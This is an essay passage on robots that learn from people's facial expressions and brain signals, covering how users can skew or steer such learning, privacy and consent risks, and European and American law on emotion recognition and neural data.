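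There is little evidence on how people change their reactions when they know those reactions are being used. The museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions for Li and colleagues were already teaching the agent with key presses, so their behavior is weak evidence about people who would otherwise only watch. For brain signals, *Promises but Also Perils* (Lavazza, 2026) cites a call for research into the open question of whether people who routinely use neurotechnology learn to regulate their thoughts and reactions because of what a device might reveal.

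Exaggeration may even help a decoder. The greater danger is a mapping that learned from people who didn't know about it and then has to interpret people who do. Say the uninformed people smiled after 50 percent of good actions and 10 percent of bad ones. Each smile then multiplies the odds that the robot did well by 5, and each missing smile multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A polite owner who knows that the robot is learning smiles at it 60 percent of the time, whatever it does. It loads her dishwasher badly ten times and sees six smiles. If it started with even odds, they are now

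5⁶ × 0.56⁴ ≈ 1,500 to 1

in favour of its way of loading.

Training the mapping on people who know their reactions are being used would correct the error, because the network would learn to give such smiles little weight. But the designer would then be collecting both deliberate and unintended reactions, with no labels to tell them apart.

### Steering a robot that other people use

Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change their behaviour to manipulate it, which can harm others who share the system. They give the example of a hospital robot that tries to move through busy walkways without disrupting anyone.

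In a hypothetical case, this robot loses a point for every frown and can choose between two corridors. A doctor in the east corridor dislikes the noise, has discovered that frowning keeps the robot away, and frowns on all ten of its daily trips. In the west corridor the robot gets in the way of 30 patients a day, and one in five of them frowns. The robot loses 10 points a day in the east corridor and 6 in the west, so it learns to drive past the patients. The doctor may not intend them any harm, or even know that the robot now goes that way.

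The hospital could limit each person's influence to one point a day. The east corridor's penalty would then be 1 point, and the west corridor's would still be 6. To apply the limit, however, the robot would have to recognise the same person on different trips. That means storing data that identifies patients and staff, which would reduce their privacy.

### Signals that people can't easily withhold

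Involuntary signals such as the error-related potential (ErrP) make this kind of steering harder, but they are also harder to withhold. A person can turn away from a camera that reads her face, but to withhold an ErrP she would have to stop watching the robot or take off the electrodes.

Lavazza argues that mental privacy gives people the room they need to consider an impulse and reject it. If others could see tentative thoughts, they might mistake them for settled convictions. An ErrP occurs before a person has had much time to reconsider. She may be startled when a robot puts a knife in an unfamiliar drawer and decide a moment later that the drawer is a better place for it, but the decoder has only her initial response.

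The same methods can also serve purposes unrelated to teaching a robot. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could record people's reactions to advertisements, political messages or online content without their consent. It could use those reactions to infer people's beliefs about sensitive topics, make messages more persuasive or influence their behavior. This would need little new technology, because a program can relate facial expressions to slogans in much the same way as it relates them to a taxi's collisions.

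Poor decoding offers people limited protection. If a single reading of whether someone likes a politician is right only 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 independent readings is right about 98 percent of the time. A phone or home robot could collect that many in a few weeks. Lavazza points out that wrong inferences can also do harm when somebody treats them as a reliable account of a person.

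Consent to one use of a person's data does not cover other uses. In Lavazza's example, a person allows a brain-computer interface to decode her inner speech while it is switched on, but objects to continuous recording, long-term storage or training other systems on her data. Recordings can easily be reused for new purposes. For example, other researchers used Ehrlich and Cheng's recordings to train simulated robot arms. That reuse looks harmless, but the same recordings could be used in other projects.

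Lavazza proposes that devices should signal unauthorised collection or transmission of brain data and prevent it where possible, and that users should control when decoding begins. One experimental speech interface starts decoding only after its user imagines an activation phrase. Similarly, a robot could be set to learn from its owner's reactions only after she switches learning on. But switching it on would remind her each time that the robot was about to learn from her.

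### Provoking a response in order to read it

A system can prompt reactions instead of waiting for them. *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics* (Krol and Zander, 2019) describes *cognitive probing*, in which a computer does something, or uses something it was going to do anyway, to learn from the user's brain response. For instance, it might play occasional odd sounds to measure how busy the user is. It might also detect that certain notifications increase the user's workload, and hold them back when the user is already busy.

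Robots that learn from ErrPs already do something similar. The self-calibrating cursor, for example, made some moves to find out what a brain signal meant, whereas the clowning robot in the previous section acted to get approval. But a program that has learned what causes each response can also use that knowledge to influence the person.

Krol and Zander discuss a speculative example, a book that monitors its reader's brain activity. The book might use her responses to particular passages to infer which character she likes best, then rewrite the following chapters to change her experience. They suggest safeguards against feedback loops that lead to extreme emotions. Such a loop could arise if the book were rewarded for strong responses, found that frightening scenes produced them, and kept making the story more frightening.

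Probes can be hidden, and people may be unable to suppress their responses. Krol and Zander therefore call for full disclosure and informed consent, and want the data to remain the property of the person who produced it. At work, they want employees to control access to their individual responses and to any general model the system has built of them. They also want regulation against unauthorised access in place before employers use such systems.

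Full disclosure may not weaken the signal much, because an odd sound can still produce a brain response in someone who expects odd sounds. Informed consent is harder to obtain, because if the program chooses its own probes, nobody can list in advance everything it will measure. A person could agree to let it measure her workload and later discover that it had also learned which colleagues annoyed her. A workable condition would be for the designer to limit what the program may investigate and ask for her consent again before adding anything.

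### The law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. It allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Recital 44, in the Act's explanatory preamble, cites the "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability" of such systems, as quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The first two objections resemble Barrett and colleagues' findings about faces. The recital also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, according to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy.

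The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which under the Act includes facial images and other physical, physiological or behavioural measurements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers inferring intentions.

Recital 18 lists satisfaction and amusement among the emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Detecting a smile or a frown counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion.

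Where the Act permits emotion recognition, organisations that use it must inform the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, so manufacturers will have to manage their risks, document how they work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide named after the regulation, the amendment delayed these high-risk duties by 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force. It also added two bans, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The dates below come from Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, COBALT's guide to the Omnibus and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

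| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Inferring emotions at work or in education, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | Permitted emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

An organisation that uses permitted emotion recognition in Europe has a legal duty to tell people about it, so it can't keep them unaware to get more natural reactions.

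### Neural data in the United States and UNESCO's recommendation

Several American states protect neural data through their privacy laws. Colorado added neural data to its privacy act as sensitive data in 2024, so companies need a consumer's consent to process it. But the amendment covers biological data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. A decoder that turns brain signals into reward without identifying anyone might therefore fall outside the amendment. The act also does not protect people in their role as employees.

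California also passed a neural-data law in 2024. Its definition of neural data covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. An EEG recording therefore counts, but an emotion that software infers from a smile does not. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive data, but the business doesn't generally need their permission to start using it. Montana and Connecticut passed neural-data laws in 2025.

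UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It isn't legally binding, so it has practical force only where governments write its principles into law.

### A warehouse robot, a home robot and a prosthesis

If a robot that hands parcels to warehouse workers estimates their annoyance from their faces and uses the estimate as reward, the European ban applies. The manufacturer could switch to a mapping like EMPATHIC's, which predicts reward without naming an emotion, and argue that it measures the robot's performance. That argument looks weak if the mapping works because faces reveal satisfaction, but the Act does not explicitly settle the point. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, authorities have to assess each case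 individually. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding.

A robot that stops when a worker looks alarmed is more likely to qualify for the safety exception. If the company also used those expressions to train the robot to make faster handovers, the purpose would no longer be safety. Consent wouldn't make the system lawful, and it would be doubtful anyway because workers may fear losing their jobs if they refuse. Workers who suspect their manager can see the results also have a reason to smile at bad handovers. A button for reporting bad handovers would avoid the ban on emotion recognition and give the robot a clearer signal.

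At home, the Act permits the robot to infer emotions, subject to the high-risk duties that apply from December 2027. The duty to inform people applies only to professional users, so an owner who uses the robot privately doesn't have to warn her guests under this rule, even though her children and visitors may be training it. A light that shows when the robot is learning, and a setting that restricts learning to people who have agreed, would give them some of the protection that the rule leaves out. The drawback of the setting is that the robot has to recognise faces, which the hospital would also need to limit the doctor's influence.

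A prosthetic arm that learns from its user's ErrPs raises fewer consent problems, since she benefits directly and the feedback concerns her own arm. An ErrP isn't obviously an emotion, but it can reveal that the arm did something she didn't intend, so the decoder may be inferring an intention. The European definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but the workplace ban seems to leave this out. Even if a regulator classed the ErrP as an emotion, she could probably still wear the arm at work under the medical exception.

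Her consent could still become outdated as the arm changes. Tesink and colleagues (2026) discuss whether self-adapting neurotechnology might infringe users' mental rights by intervening in the brain in ways that go beyond their initial consent. An arm that only records brain signals doesn't intervene in this sense, but an update might let it infer her mood or attention. The manufacturer might also want her recordings for a pooled decoder that spares new users a long calibration. She could reasonably agree to share her recordings but refuse the mood detection, so the manufacturer should ask her about each separately and keep the arm working whatever she answers.
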